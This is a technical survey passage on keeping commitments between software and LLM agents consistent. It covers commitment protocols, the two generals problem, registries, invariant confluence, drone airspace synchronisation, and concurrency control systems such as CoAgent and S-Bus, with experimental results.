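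The order follows from these needs. Alder can't pay before receiving the offer, because the payment needs a booking number, which only the offer produces. *Kiko* (2026) calls this principle information causality. The related principle of information integrity rules out messages with conflicting information in the same run of a protocol, so the hotel can't send two offers with different prices under one booking number.

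The second description uses Cupid (Chopra and Singh, 2015), a language for commitments. Each Cupid specification lists the events that create, activate and fulfil a commitment, along with any deadlines. Here, the offer creates the hotel's commitment, a payment within 30 minutes activates it, and delivery of the keys within, say, five hours of the payment fulfils it.

Cupid turns each stage of a commitment into a database query that each agent can run on its own messages. Alder's database contains the offer and the payment, so a query for active commitments returns the one for the rooms. The hotel's database contains only the offer, so the same query returns nothing.

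Tosca then works out which events each side has to learn about:

| If this agent infers | that the commitment has been | then this agent must be able to infer it too |
|---|---|---|
| Alder (creditor) | created, made active or violated | the hotel |
| the hotel (debtor) | fulfilled or allowed to expire | Alder |

The debtor has to know when the creditor can expect more from it, and the creditor has to know when it can expect less. Tosca traces each event back to the messages behind it. The hotel sent the offer, but it neither sends nor receives the payment message, so Tosca adds a notice from Alder to the hotel. The notice must include the payment number, so it can't precede the payment.

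The method also handles exceptions and commitments that depend on one another. If delivering the keys fulfils the commitment unless Alder reports that the rooms are unusable, the hotel has to learn about any such report. If the payment service has promised to pay the hotel once it provides the rooms, the service has to learn that Alder received the keys. Tosca adds a message wherever the original protocol omits one of these notices.

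The resulting protocol is safe and live if the original was, and the parties can reach alignment from any point in a run by exchanging further messages. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) later combined Cupid and BSPL in a working system for programming agents.

In the purchase above, the notice solves the problem if it reaches the hotel at 17:59, because both sides then infer that the commitment is active. A notice that arrives at 18:02 doesn't solve it, because the proof only applies when messages arrive early enough for both sides to draw the same conclusions. Tosca suggests making time limits about ten times longer than the greatest message delay and difference between clocks. Late notices would then be rarer, but Alder could still pay in the last minute and the notice could arrive after the deadline.

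Basing the deadline on a time that both parties can read, such as the payment service's timestamp, would help more. If a notice arrived at 18:02 with a payment timestamp of 17:57, the hotel would know that its commitment was active. The hotel would still have to hold the rooms for a few minutes after 18:00 in case such a notice was on its way.

Tosca doesn't resolve the race between cancellation and payment, because its commitment lifecycle doesn't include cancellation or release. It makes the notices possible, but Alder's agent still has to send them.

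### The two generals

Exchanging more confirmations cannot make both parties certain they agree. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains why, using the two generals problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills and will win only if they attack together. Neither general will attack without being sure the other will, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

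General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A can't count on B to attack until B's confirmation arrives, and B can't count on A to attack without knowing that A received the confirmation. So A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. Suppose a plan worked with some number of delivered messages. Whoever sent the last one would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general would have to attack even if it hadn't arrived. The plan would therefore work without that message. The same argument would remove each earlier message in turn, until none were left. But then B would never have heard about the attack.

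The generals lack common knowledge of the attack. They would have it if both knew about the attack, both knew that both knew, and so on without end. Each message adds at most one level of this knowledge. No exchange of messages can make an agreement common knowledge if messages can get lost, or if they always arrive but there is no limit on how long they take.

When Alder's notice reaches the hotel in time, Alder and the hotel both infer an active commitment, so they are aligned even though Alder doesn't know that the notice arrived. In 2015 Chopra and Singh proved that agents progress towards alignment if they send the required notices and every message eventually arrives.

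If messages can disappear for good, even this weaker result can't be guaranteed, because the only notice of a payment might never arrive. Sending several copies reduces the risk: if the network loses one message in ten, independently, it loses all five copies of a notice once in 100,000 times. The generals could likewise make it very probable, though never certain, that both would attack. A hotel and an airline can usually accept such a risk, since a refund can repair much of the damage.

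### Checking for conflicts from one side

A conflict detector that reads only one party's messages will miss some real conflicts and report some that don't exist. At 18:01 the hotel's detector allows the promise to Birch because its record shows that the offer to Alder has expired. If Alder's payment counts from when Alder made it, the detector has missed a conflict.

The opposite mistake occurs if Alder finds beds elsewhere and releases the hotel from its commitment, but the message hasn't arrived when Birch asks for the rooms. The hotel's detector still counts the 20 rooms promised to Alder, so it reports a conflict with a commitment that Alder has already given up. This false alarm can occur even though the hotel and Alder count as aligned. They are aligned because only the debtor still infers the commitment, which is harmless to Alder.

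Creditors can make similar mistakes. If Alder has promised beds to its passengers and the hotel's cancellation has not yet reached it, Alder's detector still counts 20 rooms that the hotel no longer intends to provide.

Alder and the hotel have what Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge of the missed conflict at 18:01. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. Alder knows that it paid at 17:57, and the hotel knows that it promised the rooms to Birch, but neither knows both. Someone has to combine the two records to find the conflict.

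Until then, the hotel can be cautious. For a few minutes after an offer expires or the hotel cancels it, the detector can check new requests with and without the old commitment. If there are enough rooms either way, the hotel can accept at once. Otherwise, it can wait or ask Alder. This prevents conflicts caused by short delays, but the hotel may lose customers who won't wait.

Someone who reads both parties' logs can find more conflicts but must still allow for messages in transit. At 17:58 the logs would show a disagreement about Alder's booking that a prompt notice would resolve. The parties could instead use one shared record to determine which event came first. In the shopping system that Christie and colleagues built, an agent may send requests to complete and to cancel a purchase at the same time, and a shared server can resolve the conflict by accepting whichever request arrives first.

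## Central and distributed registries of commitments

When the hotel promised the rooms to Birch at 18:01, it did not know that Alder had paid for them at 17:57. A registry, a record of commitments that a program can check new ones against, would put both facts in one place. If the program also refuses any new commitment that conflicts with the record, it runs an admission check for everyone who uses the registry.

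The argument that a registry prevents conflicts has four premises:

1. The registry contains every commitment that draws on the resource.
2. A program can compare the entries.
3. The program checks a new commitment and accepts it in a single step.
4. The program has correct information about the resource, such as the number of rooms.

If all four hold, the hotel can never owe more rooms than it has, because every booking has passed a check against all the others. In practice, each can easily fail.

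The first premise fails if even one entry is missing. The extraction program may overlook a promise that the hotel's agent made by email, or the front desk may sell rooms by phone. The second premise requires shared names and units. In *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026), the parties agree in advance on a profile that defines quantities, prices, rounding and cancellation charges. A program must not accept an offer automatically if it can't calculate the offer's maximum cost under this profile.

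The third premise fails when two requests arrive together. Suppose one room is left. The program reads "1 room free" for Alder, reads the same for Birch, and then accepts both. Each check was correct when the program ran it. To prevent this, the program has to record the result of one check before it begins the next.

The fourth premise fails if the hotel closes three rooms after a burst pipe and nobody updates the registry, or if the registry keeps its own count while the hotel's website sells rooms from a separate one. Eberhardt and Habiba therefore require the check to run on the real booking ledger, or through an interface that reserves rooms in that ledger.

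### Promises that agents hide or invent

The hotel has a reason to hide its promise to Alder if Birch offers more for the same rooms. Alder wants the promise registered, because the entry blocks later entries for those rooms. A marketplace could therefore rule that only registered promises bind the rooms, and Alder would then insist on seeing the entry before paying. The rule works only if whoever settles disputes applies it and the hotel can't delete the entry. It doesn't help when both parties want secrecy, for example because they have agreed on an unusually low price.

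Agents could also register promises to block a rival. Suppose Birch's agent reserves all 20 rooms without intending to pay, lets the reservation expire after half an hour, and reserves them again. Every reservation passes the check, so the registry rejects Alder's request even though the hotel is empty. Requiring the hotel's signature would stop Birch from inventing a promise, but it wouldn't prevent this, because the hotel agreed to the reservations in good faith. A deposit would make blocking expensive, but it would also deter honest customers who are still comparing offers. If the registry ignored unpaid reservations, Birch couldn't block anyone, but two airlines could again hold offers for the same rooms.

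A registry can reveal private information by answering requests. If anyone may ask whether a given number of rooms is available, five yes-or-no questions are enough to find out how many of a hotel's 20 rooms are free. There are 21 possibilities, from 0 to 20, and five answers can distinguish 32. A competitor could learn the hotel's occupancy every evening this way.

### When registries can work separately

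A single registry for everyone is hard to arrange, so it matters whether several registries can accept commitments without consulting each other. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives an exact condition for when this is possible, called invariant confluence.

An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "the hotel has promised no more than 20 rooms". Suppose two registries start with the same record. Each accepts commitments for a while without contacting the other, and its own record satisfies the invariant at every step. They then merge their records. The operations they used are invariant confluent if the merged record always satisfies the invariant too:

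$$I(D_i \sqcup D_j) = \text{true}$$

Here I is the invariant, ⊔ merges two records, and the formula must hold for all records Dᵢ and Dⱼ that the registries could reach from a common starting point.

Bailis and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the registries to answer every request without waiting for each other, keep the invariant true in every copy, and still end up with the same record. If it fails, there are two series of bookings that are each harmless alone but break the invariant together. A registry that accepts one series can't tell whether the other registry is accepting the second without contacting it.

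The answer depends on the operation as well as the invariant. Applied to bookings, the results of Bailis and colleagues for common database operations look like this:

| Operation | Invariant | Safe without contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Return a cancelled room to stock | The number of free rooms is never below zero | Yes |
| Take a room out of stock | The number of free rooms is never below zero | No |
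| Give a booking any unused number | No two bookings have the same number | Yes, if each registry has its own range |
| Give a booking a number the customer chose | No two bookings have the same number | No |
| Accept an offer | Every acceptance refers to an existing offer | Yes |
| Withdraw an offer | Every acceptance refers to an existing offer | No |
| Withdraw an offer and all its acceptances | Every acceptance refers to an existing offer | Yes |

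The last operation keeps the records consistent, but a customer who has accepted the offer loses the rooms.

Many business rules can be maintained without coordination. In TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, ten of the twelve invariants are confluent, and the other two require sequential order numbers. Bailis and colleagues used this to build a prototype that processed more than 12.7 million orders a second on 200 servers, about 25 times the best earlier result. A hotel can't expect to avoid coordination to the same extent, because it has a fixed number of rooms and none of the twelve invariants limits stock.

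The analysis also protects only the invariants that someone has written down, just as a conflict checker depends on someone supplying its domain rules.

### The last room

Suppose the hotel sells through two registries, East and West, and has one room left:

| Event | East's record | West's record |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 room free | 1 room free |
| Alder books through East | 0 rooms free | 1 room free |
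| Birch books through West | 0 rooms free | 0 rooms free |
| The registries merge their records | 2 rooms promised, 1 exists | 2 rooms promised, 1 exists |

Each registry correctly checked its booking against its own record. Merging the records more often would make the error rarer, but it could still occur if both bookings arrived between two merges.

The hotel can avoid this by giving each registry a share of the rooms in advance. If East may promise up to 12 of the 20 rooms and West up to 8, together they can never promise more than 20. Each registry can check its limit against its own bookings, without contacting the other. The separate ranges for booking numbers work the same way.

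The disadvantage is that free rooms can end up in the wrong registry. Suppose East has 4 rooms left and West has 5. A customer who wants 6 rooms can't get them from either, although the hotel has 9. West could transfer 2 rooms to East, but it has to subtract them from its own share before sending the message. If the message gets lost, neither registry can sell those 2 rooms until West resends it, but nobody sells them twice. The transfer also needs an identifier so East doesn't count a repeated message as 2 more rooms.

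When one room is left, only one registry can hold it, and the other has to request it or refuse the booking. Shares therefore let registries consult each other less often, but they don't remove the need. They also work better for identical rooms than for Charlie's car. If East has the car for days 1 to 3 and West has it for days 4 to 6, a customer who wants days 3 and 4 needs both registries.

Registries can consult each other quickly enough for a hotel. Bailis and colleagues calculated that servers in Virginia and Oregon need about 83 milliseconds to agree on an update, which allows 12 updates a second to the same item. With eight data centres around the world, the figure falls to slightly over two, which is still plenty for 20 rooms. A failed connection is the larger risk, because registries that must agree can't sell anything until it returns, while registries with shares can keep selling.

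### Copies and separate records

A distributed registry can consist of synchronised copies of one record, or of separate records kept by the owners of the resources. These have quite different effects:

| | One central registry | Synchronised copies | One registry per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Can hold everyone's commitments | Can hold everyone's commitments | Holds only the owner's commitments |
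| Delay | One request and reply | Copies must agree before accepting | Owner can check its own resource at once |
| Failure | All checks stop | Some copies can fail | Only that owner's checks stop |
| Privacy | The operator can see every deal | Every host may see every deal | Each owner sees its own deals |
| Power | The operator can exclude or favour participants | The hosts share control | Each owner can falsify its own record |

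*Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, 2011) argues against a central store mainly because it is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. For agents of competing firms, privacy and power may be stronger objections. A marketplace that ran the only registry would see what every airline pays and could give its own travel agency first choice of rooms.

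Keeping a separate registry for each owner still allows many conflicts to be found, because many concern a resource that one party controls. The hotel can find its own double booking, and Alder can find out whether it has spent its budget twice, without seeing the other's records. Separate registries miss conflicts over something that belongs to nobody in particular or that several parties sell.

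### Drone flights

Drone operators have a shared registry for airspace. Each operator works through a service supplier that files its planned flights. Standard F3548-21, from the standards organization ASTM (2022), covers how these suppliers exchange data and detect conflicts before take-off. InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization* provides software for the shared part, known as the discovery and synchronisation service.

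Suppose one supplier has already filed a flight over a harbour from 10:00 to 10:10, and another wants to fly nearby:

1. The new supplier asks the service which plans exist for that area and time.
2. The service returns a reference to the harbour flight and says which supplier manages it.
3. The new supplier obtains the details from the other supplier, along with the plan's current version number, and moves its own flight out of the way.
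4. It files its plan together with that version number.
5. The service accepts the plan only if the supplier has given the current version numbers of all the relevant plans.

If a third supplier files a flight between steps 3 and 5, the new supplier won't have that flight's version number, so the service refuses the plan and the supplier has to check for other flights again. The service checks and accepts a plan in one step, but nobody has to lock the airspace while planning. In a test report from InterUSS, the service correctly refused a plan that lacked the version number of an overlapping plan, and its reply listed the conflicting plan.

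The version number proves only that the supplier had seen the other plan, so the method still relies on each supplier to compare the flight paths correctly. The method also doesn't stop an operator from filing flights it never intends to make.

*Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*, a NASA report (Rios, 2024), explains that several organizations each run a synchronized copy of the service, and that a supplier gets the same result from any of them. The participants chose this design partly for robustness and partly to avoid having to "pick a winner" to run the system. The limit that Bailis and colleagues proved still applies, since two copies that worked separately could each accept a flight through the same space. The copies therefore use a database that keeps them consistent.

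Using two separate groups of copies would be harder. Rios compares it to prisoners in different cells who play chess by calling out their moves, each on their own board. The game can work, but the boards may diverge. If competing marketplaces each ran a registry for the same hotels, their registries could diverge in the same way.

The test report shows that the software follows the standard, but not how many conflicts it prevents in daily traffic. Drone flights are also easier to register than promises. Coordinates and times mean the same thing to every supplier, so the service needs no table showing that "Herbie" and "the white Beetle" are the same car. An authority can require suppliers to take part, and operators can share where they will fly without revealing their prices or customers.

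One exception in the drone rules would also be useful for commitments. A supplier doesn't have to provide version numbers when it reports that a drone has left its plan or has an emergency, because the flight is already happening and rejecting the report would make the registry wrong. A registry of commitments should likewise record a conflicting commitment that the hotel has already made, even though the registry would have rejected it if the hotel had proposed it first.

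### Local stores of norms

Gaertner and colleagues divide the record by activity, so negotiation, payment and delivery each have a store of the norms that apply there. Events in one activity can add norms to another's store.

Each store runs the same algorithm whenever it receives a new norm:

| New norm | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|
| Permission | Adds it |
| Ban on one exact action | Discards it if it conflicts with an obligation, and otherwise adds it |
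| Ban covering many possible actions | Adds it, with an exception for each conflicting obligation |
| Obligation | Adds it, deletes any conflicting ban on one exact action, and adds an exception to any wider ban |

In the copper example, the store already bans Rod from delivering anything to Jules when Jules's payment adds an obligation for Rod to deliver copper to him. The algorithm keeps the ban but makes an exception for this delivery, so Rod must deliver the copper and still may not deliver wire. If the market later removes the obligation, it also removes the exception. A ban that the algorithm deleted or discarded doesn't come back, because the store has no copy of it.

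The algorithm goes through the store once for each new norm, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of stored norms. Adding a norm to a store of 1,000 takes at most 1,000 comparisons.

However, the algorithm compares obligations only with bans, and only within one store, so it is unsuitable for the hotel. It would add the promises to Alder and Birch without comparing them, because both oblige the hotel to provide rooms. It would also miss a conflict between a ban in the payment store and an obligation in the delivery store. When it does find a conflict, it always weakens the ban, which doesn't suit promises to customers.

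The 2011 version by Vasconcelos and colleagues handles missing entries better. Every outside agent has a "governor", a program that passes on its messages and can reject any that break the rules. A separate manager keeps the store for each activity. Inside the market, agents can reach one another only through governors, so they can't make a promise there without a record of it, though they can still talk elsewhere. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the design scales well because the programs can run on different machines, but don't measure this.

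### A commitment graph that no agent sees in full

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the record further, so that each agent sees only the commitments it is a party to. Their mechanism, RCM, coordinates teams of LLM agents that have different tools and hand work to one another. A commitment goes through these steps:

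1. An agent that needs help looks in a directory of agents and sends a proposal to one or two of them. The proposal states the result it wants, when the work should start, how to tell that it is complete, and what permissions and budget apply.
2. If another agent accepts that version of the proposal, it owes the result. The first agent remains responsible for monitoring the work and for finding a replacement if it fails.
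3. The second agent may hand parts of the work to others in the same way. The mechanism records which commitments support which.
4. The second agent reports progress and problems, then submits its result with evidence.
5. The first agent checks the evidence before it marks the commitment as fulfilled.

All these links form a graph that changes as the agents work. On Claw-Eval, a set of tasks in which tools sometimes fail, teams of 16 agents using GPT-5.4 scored 72.8 with RCM, compared with 66.5 for the best of ten other coordination methods. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the record of each commitment's status, the score fell to 56.6, so tracking commitments helped the agents finish their work.

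The mechanism has no explicit check for conflicts between commitments. Its rules stop an agent from starting work before the parties have agreed and from reopening a commitment it has fulfilled, but they don't stop it from accepting two jobs when it can finish only one. An agent could add that check itself, because it can see all its own commitments. But if two agents had each promised the same machine to someone else, they could not find the conflict this way, because neither can see the other's promise.

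The same limit applies to deadlock. Agents that pass work around in a circle can't see the whole circle, but they could detect it with Chandy, Haas and Misra's probe algorithm.

The agents in these experiments also shared one task, so they had no reason to hide or invent commitments. The measures of responsibility cover whether agents report failures, respond to them and finish the task, but not whether they make incompatible promises.

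### Reserving before accepting

Eberhardt and Habiba designed records for agents that do have competing interests. In their main example, an airline needs 300 rooms after a flight disruption and has a budget of 200,000 dirhams. Each company has a gateway, a program that controls its resources and is the only one allowed to sign for it. The airline's agent can negotiate with a hotel in any way it likes, but a booking has to go through these steps:

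1. The hotel sends an offer with exact terms and a version number, for example 120 rooms at 600 dirhams each.
2. The airline's gateway checks that the agent has authority to accept, and that money already committed, money reserved and the new maximum cost together stay within the budget.
3. In one transaction, the gateway reserves 72,000 dirhams and stores the acceptance. Only then does it send the acceptance.
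4. The hotel's gateway checks that the acceptance refers to the current offer and that enough rooms are free. In one transaction, it either allocates the rooms and stores a confirmation, or closes the offer.
5. On receiving the confirmation, the airline's gateway changes the reservation into committed spending. It releases the money only if it receives proof that the hotel closed the offer.

In step 3, the airline reserves the money before it sends the acceptance, because otherwise another agent could spend the money in between. If the program crashes after reserving the money, it sends the stored acceptance when it restarts, and the hotel recognises any repeated copy.

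The same rules let the airline make three deals without exceeding its budget:

| Hotel | Rooms and price | Reserved | Left of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 at 600 | 72,000 | 128,000 |
| B | 100 at 580 | 58,000 | 70,000 |
| C | 80 at 650 | 52,000 | 18,000 |

In the case of Alder and Birch, the design would avoid the double booking by delaying the hotel's commitment. The hotel could offer the same 20 rooms to both airlines, because an offer wouldn't yet bind it. If both accepted, it would confirm one and close the other offer. An offer would be worth less, however, because Alder could no longer count on getting the rooms by accepting in time, and its money would stay reserved until the hotel decided.

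That wait can be long. A timeout doesn't release the money, because the hotel may have sent a confirmation that hasn't arrived. If hotel A never answered, the airline could still book B and C, but it would have 18,000 dirhams left to replace 120 rooms, enough for 30 at 600 each. A hotel could deliberately delay its answer to keep a customer from going elsewhere.

Eberhardt and Habiba prove that accepted deals never exceed the budget and that the hotel can't both confirm and close the same offer. They also tested a small model with two deals and found no rule violations in its reachable states, which numbered between 448 and 576 depending on the setup. When they removed the budget or inventory check, overcommitment became possible. When they released money after a timeout, the airline could owe for a confirmed booking without having the money set aside.

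These results assume honest gateways, which Eberhardt and Habiba have specified but not built. A signed confirmation identifies who made the promise, but the hotel controls its own gateway and can sign one even when it has no rooms.

The design was meant to test whether a shared record helps companies coordinate, but competing hotels could share very little. Hotel A must not see the other offers or learn how many rooms the airline still needs, because it could then raise its price late in the evening. Each hotel therefore sees only its own deal, as it would with private messages, and only the airline can link all three deals. An auditor who joined the airline later could use those links to work out why it had paid different prices, but carefully kept ordinary records could provide the same information.

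Even permitted messages can reveal secrets. If the airline offers hotel A 560 dirhams because hotel B has asked for 580, A can infer something about B's offer from the price. Eberhardt and Habiba give a simpler example in which an agent requests 20 rooms if a secret answer is no and 21 if it is yes. A program that checks only whether the number is allowed would accept both requests. The airline could limit such leaks by using a sealed-bid tender with fixed rules, but its agent would have less freedom to bargain.

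### What directories and payment mandates record

Today's agent systems already keep records that resemble parts of a registry. Going by Eberhardt and Habiba's survey of the main standards, none of them is a list of open commitments:

| Record or standard | What it provides | What a conflict check would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Agent directory, as in RCM | Identities, abilities and addresses | What the agent has already promised |
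| A2A | Descriptions of agents, tasks and messages | Whether a task conflicts with one for another customer |
| MCP | Access to tools and data | Which promises depend on the same resource |
| UCP and ACP | Formats for buying and selling | Other deals that use the same stock or money |
| AP2 mandate | Proof of what an agent may buy or pay | How much of the budget other deals have used |

Alder can learn from a directory that the hotel's agent can book rooms, but not that the agent has already promised them all. A mandate is closer to what a checker needs, because it can include a spending limit. Suppose an agent may spend up to 80,000 dirhams on any one hotel and its company has a budget of 200,000. Three deals of 80,000 would each be within the mandate, but together they would exceed the budget by 40,000. To detect this, a program has to add up the deals as well as check that each one is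 authorized.

Eberhardt and Habiba also mention MPAC, a proposed protocol for agents that work for different people. It is closer to a registry because agents must declare what they intend to do before acting on shared data, and the protocol represents any conflict as a separate record. It would still depend on agents declaring all their intentions.

### Agents that keep their objectives private

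A registry must record what agents claim, but it may not have to record why. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, tested this on a simulated power grid. Two agents built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet had to agree on settings for the same diesel generators and batteries, and neither revealed its objective function. One agent's objective was to keep costs down, which at the hour tested meant running the generators and discharging the batteries. The other's was to save fuel and charge the batteries in case of an outage.

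The agents settled their differences in three ways, with 20 trials of each. They negotiated directly, went through a mediator that was also a language model, or sent their requests to a fixed program that calculated a compromise. On the scale below, 1 is the best possible result for that agent and 0 the worst:

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
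| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed program | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Simple average of the first requests | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat the simple average, so the agents could resolve the conflict without explaining their objectives. Poudel and colleagues report that direct negotiation wasted the least but gave less consistent and less fair results. The average gap between the agents was 0.07 for both direct negotiation and the fixed program, so the difference in fairness appears only in comparisons of individual trials.

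An agent could also misrepresent its objective rather than withhold it, and the fixed program's formula could reward this. In each round, the program takes a weighted average of the requests. An agent's weight is the distance between its opening request and the previous average, divided by the distance between its current request and that same average. This is meant to reward flexibility, but an agent can appear flexible by starting with an exaggerated request.

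Suppose the cost agent really wants a battery to discharge at 10 units, the other agent wants 0, and the battery can manage 20:

| | Honest opening | Exaggerated opening |
|---|---|---|
| Opening requests | 10 and 0 | 20 and 0 |
| First average | 5 | 10 |
| Next requests | 9 and 1 | 12 and 1 |
| Weights | 1.25 and 1.25 | 5 and 1.11 |
| Next average | 5 | 10 |

By exaggerating, the cost agent gets exactly the 10 units it wanted. It also looks more cooperative than the other agent, since it has moved by 8 units and the other by only 1.

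The experiment couldn't have revealed this problem because, at the hour that Poudel and colleagues tested, both agents opened at the limits of the equipment and had no room to exaggerate. The cost agent's ideal was to run both generators and discharge both batteries at full power, while the other agent's ideal was to switch the generators off and charge the batteries at full power. A hotel registry would be similarly protected only if it had an accurate count of the passengers Alder had to house. Otherwise, Alder's agent could ask for 20 rooms when it needed 12, and seem generous when it gave some back.

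## Conflicts found only when agents act

A registry compares promises, but agents can also spoil each other's work even when their promises are compatible. This happens when they read and change the same thing at once, such as a file, a booking record or a cluster of computers. Two agents conflict over shared state if running them together gives a result that running them one after the other, in either order, could not. Database researchers call a run without such a conflict serializable.

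Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded an example on a live cluster. A bad update had put a faulty version on three services, one of them called geo. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of geo, known as a canary, to take a small share of the traffic at the next release. They acted in this order:

1. A listed the services and found the three faulty ones.
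2. B looked up which version geo was running.
3. B created the canary with that version, which was the faulty one.
4. A repaired the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty version. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it too. A saw the canary in its closing check but decided it was not part of the incident.

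The two tasks are compatible, so checking the agents' commitments would not reveal a problem. The hotel's double booking is the reverse case, because the hotel could not keep both promises even though there was no conflict over shared state. A single agent made the offers to Alder and Birch one after the other, and no other agent accessed its records in between.

B's mistake was a stale read, meaning it acted on information that another agent was about to change. Another common mistake is the lost update. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Position* with two agents that open the same file. One speeds up a function and the other fixes a bug in a different function. Each then saves the whole file, so the second save erases the changes from the first.

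It is unclear how often such conflicts occur in practice. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, tested 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework, and found interference in only one of 834 runs. Interference occurred in 97% of runs on tasks they constructed around 12 Django functions. The real changes had already passed review, which may have removed most conflicts.

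### Locking and retrying

Databases prevent these conflicts in two main ways. With locking, a program locks whatever it reads so that others can read it but not change it, takes an exclusive lock on whatever it changes, and keeps all its locks until it finishes. With optimistic checking, a program works without locks. Before it finishes, the database checks whether anything the program read has changed, and if so, the program starts again.

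Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case with both methods and with their own system, CoAgent:

| Method | Time | Canary correct? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locking | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Optimistic checking | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

With locking, A could not repair geo because B had locked it for reading, and B could not add the canary because A had locked the list of services. The agents were deadlocked after about 16 seconds, so the system cancelled B's work and B started over. With optimistic checking, both agents worked without interruption, but A finished first. B had read the whole cluster at the start, so its check failed and it had to repeat about 32 seconds of work.

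Waiting and repeating work cause little delay in a database, where a transaction takes milliseconds. An LLM agent may think for minutes between reading something and acting on it. It also tends to read much more than it needs, such as an entire code repository. Its locks therefore block many other agents, and its checks often fail because of changes that don't affect its plan. It is hard to limit the locks and checks to what matters, because the agent doesn't record which of the things it read its plan depends on. Optimistic checking has a further problem on a live cluster, because a change to a running service takes effect at once, whereas a database can keep changes private until the check passes.

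The software company Cursor had similar trouble with locks when it ran many coding agents on one project. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Optimistic checking was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. In the design Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*, planners hand out tasks and workers each edit their own copy of the code. The design tolerates some collisions and leaves later agents to fix them. This suits code better than hotel rooms, because an agent can clean up code before release, while guests may need the room that night.

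### Telling the agent what changed

CoAgent ranks the agents before they start, and aims for the result they would have produced by working one after another in that order. It has three main rules:

1. **Reading.** An agent sees changes by agents ranked before it, but not changes by agents ranked after it.
2. **Writing.** Changes normally take effect at once. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already changed, CoAgent puts the changes in the right order, undoing and reapplying them where necessary.
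3. **Notices.** If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later one. That agent's model judges whether its plan still holds and repairs only the affected steps.

In the canary case, B received a notice when A repaired geo. B reread geo's version and corrected the canary with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's change. The rest of B's work was still valid.

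The notices go in only one direction because agents could otherwise keep correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. Agent 1 must set x to half of y, and agent 2 must set y to half of x. Both write 4. If each then heard about the other's change, both would write 2, then 1, and so on. With a fixed order, agent 1 sets x to 4 and stops. Agent 2 learns that x is now 4 and sets y to 2, as it would have if it had started second.

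Every tool that changes something must come with a way to reverse the change, if one exists. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy. If the agents have only a general command line, a separate LLM agent builds the tools and lists what each one reads and changes.

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, half in a simulated office and half on a live cluster. They wrote the second task in each pair so that it would interfere with the first, and ran every pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash:

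| Method | Speed compared with one after the other | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | Only 13% of runs were correct |
| Locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic checking | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | About 5% less often correct than one after the other |

CoAgent's model calls cost 1.15 times as much as running the agents in turn, compared with 1.83 times for optimistic checking.

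### How well agents judge the notices

CoAgent's errors occurred in five of the 100 runs, when an agent received a notice and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. Lyu and colleagues prove that the result matches the chosen order, but the proof assumes that agents judge every notice correctly, so it doesn't cover these five runs. It also assumes that each tool's list of what it reads and changes is complete. If the agent that builds the tools leaves something out, CoAgent can't determine which agents to notify.

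A 5% error rate could be a serious problem in longer jobs. An agent judging 20 notices, each with an independent 5% chance of error, would get at least one wrong 64% of the time. The true rate is also uncertain, because the 100 runs covered only ten pairs of tasks and one model.

Other experiments suggest that notices help a lot but don't make agents reliable. When Xia and colleagues sent an agent a message describing the other agent's completed change, it recovered 82% of runs. Without such a message, an agent has to notice for itself that something it believes is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations in which, for example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. When asked for a commuting plan, the models had to recognize that the user would no longer be cycling and plan accordingly. The best model was right 55.2% of the time.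 Newer models may do better, but the gap between the two results fits the evidence from the rental shop, where models weighed a conflict sensibly once they had identified it.

A notice also has to arrive while the agent can still use it. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared warnings with advance planning in nine scripted scenarios. Warnings raised the number of successes from one to four, and planning raised it to nine. When agents edited at the same time, the warnings came after the edits, and the results were no better than with no coordination. CoAgent's notices can also arrive late, but its agents then repair their earlier work.

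### Reconstructing what an agent read

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) also uses optimistic checking, but it records what each agent reads without the agent having to report it. S-Bus is a server that holds the agents' shared documents and logs every document an agent requests, along with its version number. When the agent saves its own document, S-Bus rejects the change if any other document in the log now has a newer version.

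Suppose an agent reads version 3 of a database description and starts writing a script for it. Another agent then saves version 4, which describes a different kind of database. S-Bus refuses the first agent's script, so that agent has to read the new description and rewrite the script. In one of Khan's experiments, 590 of 639 saved changes relied on an outdated version when this check was off, and none of 638 did when it was on.

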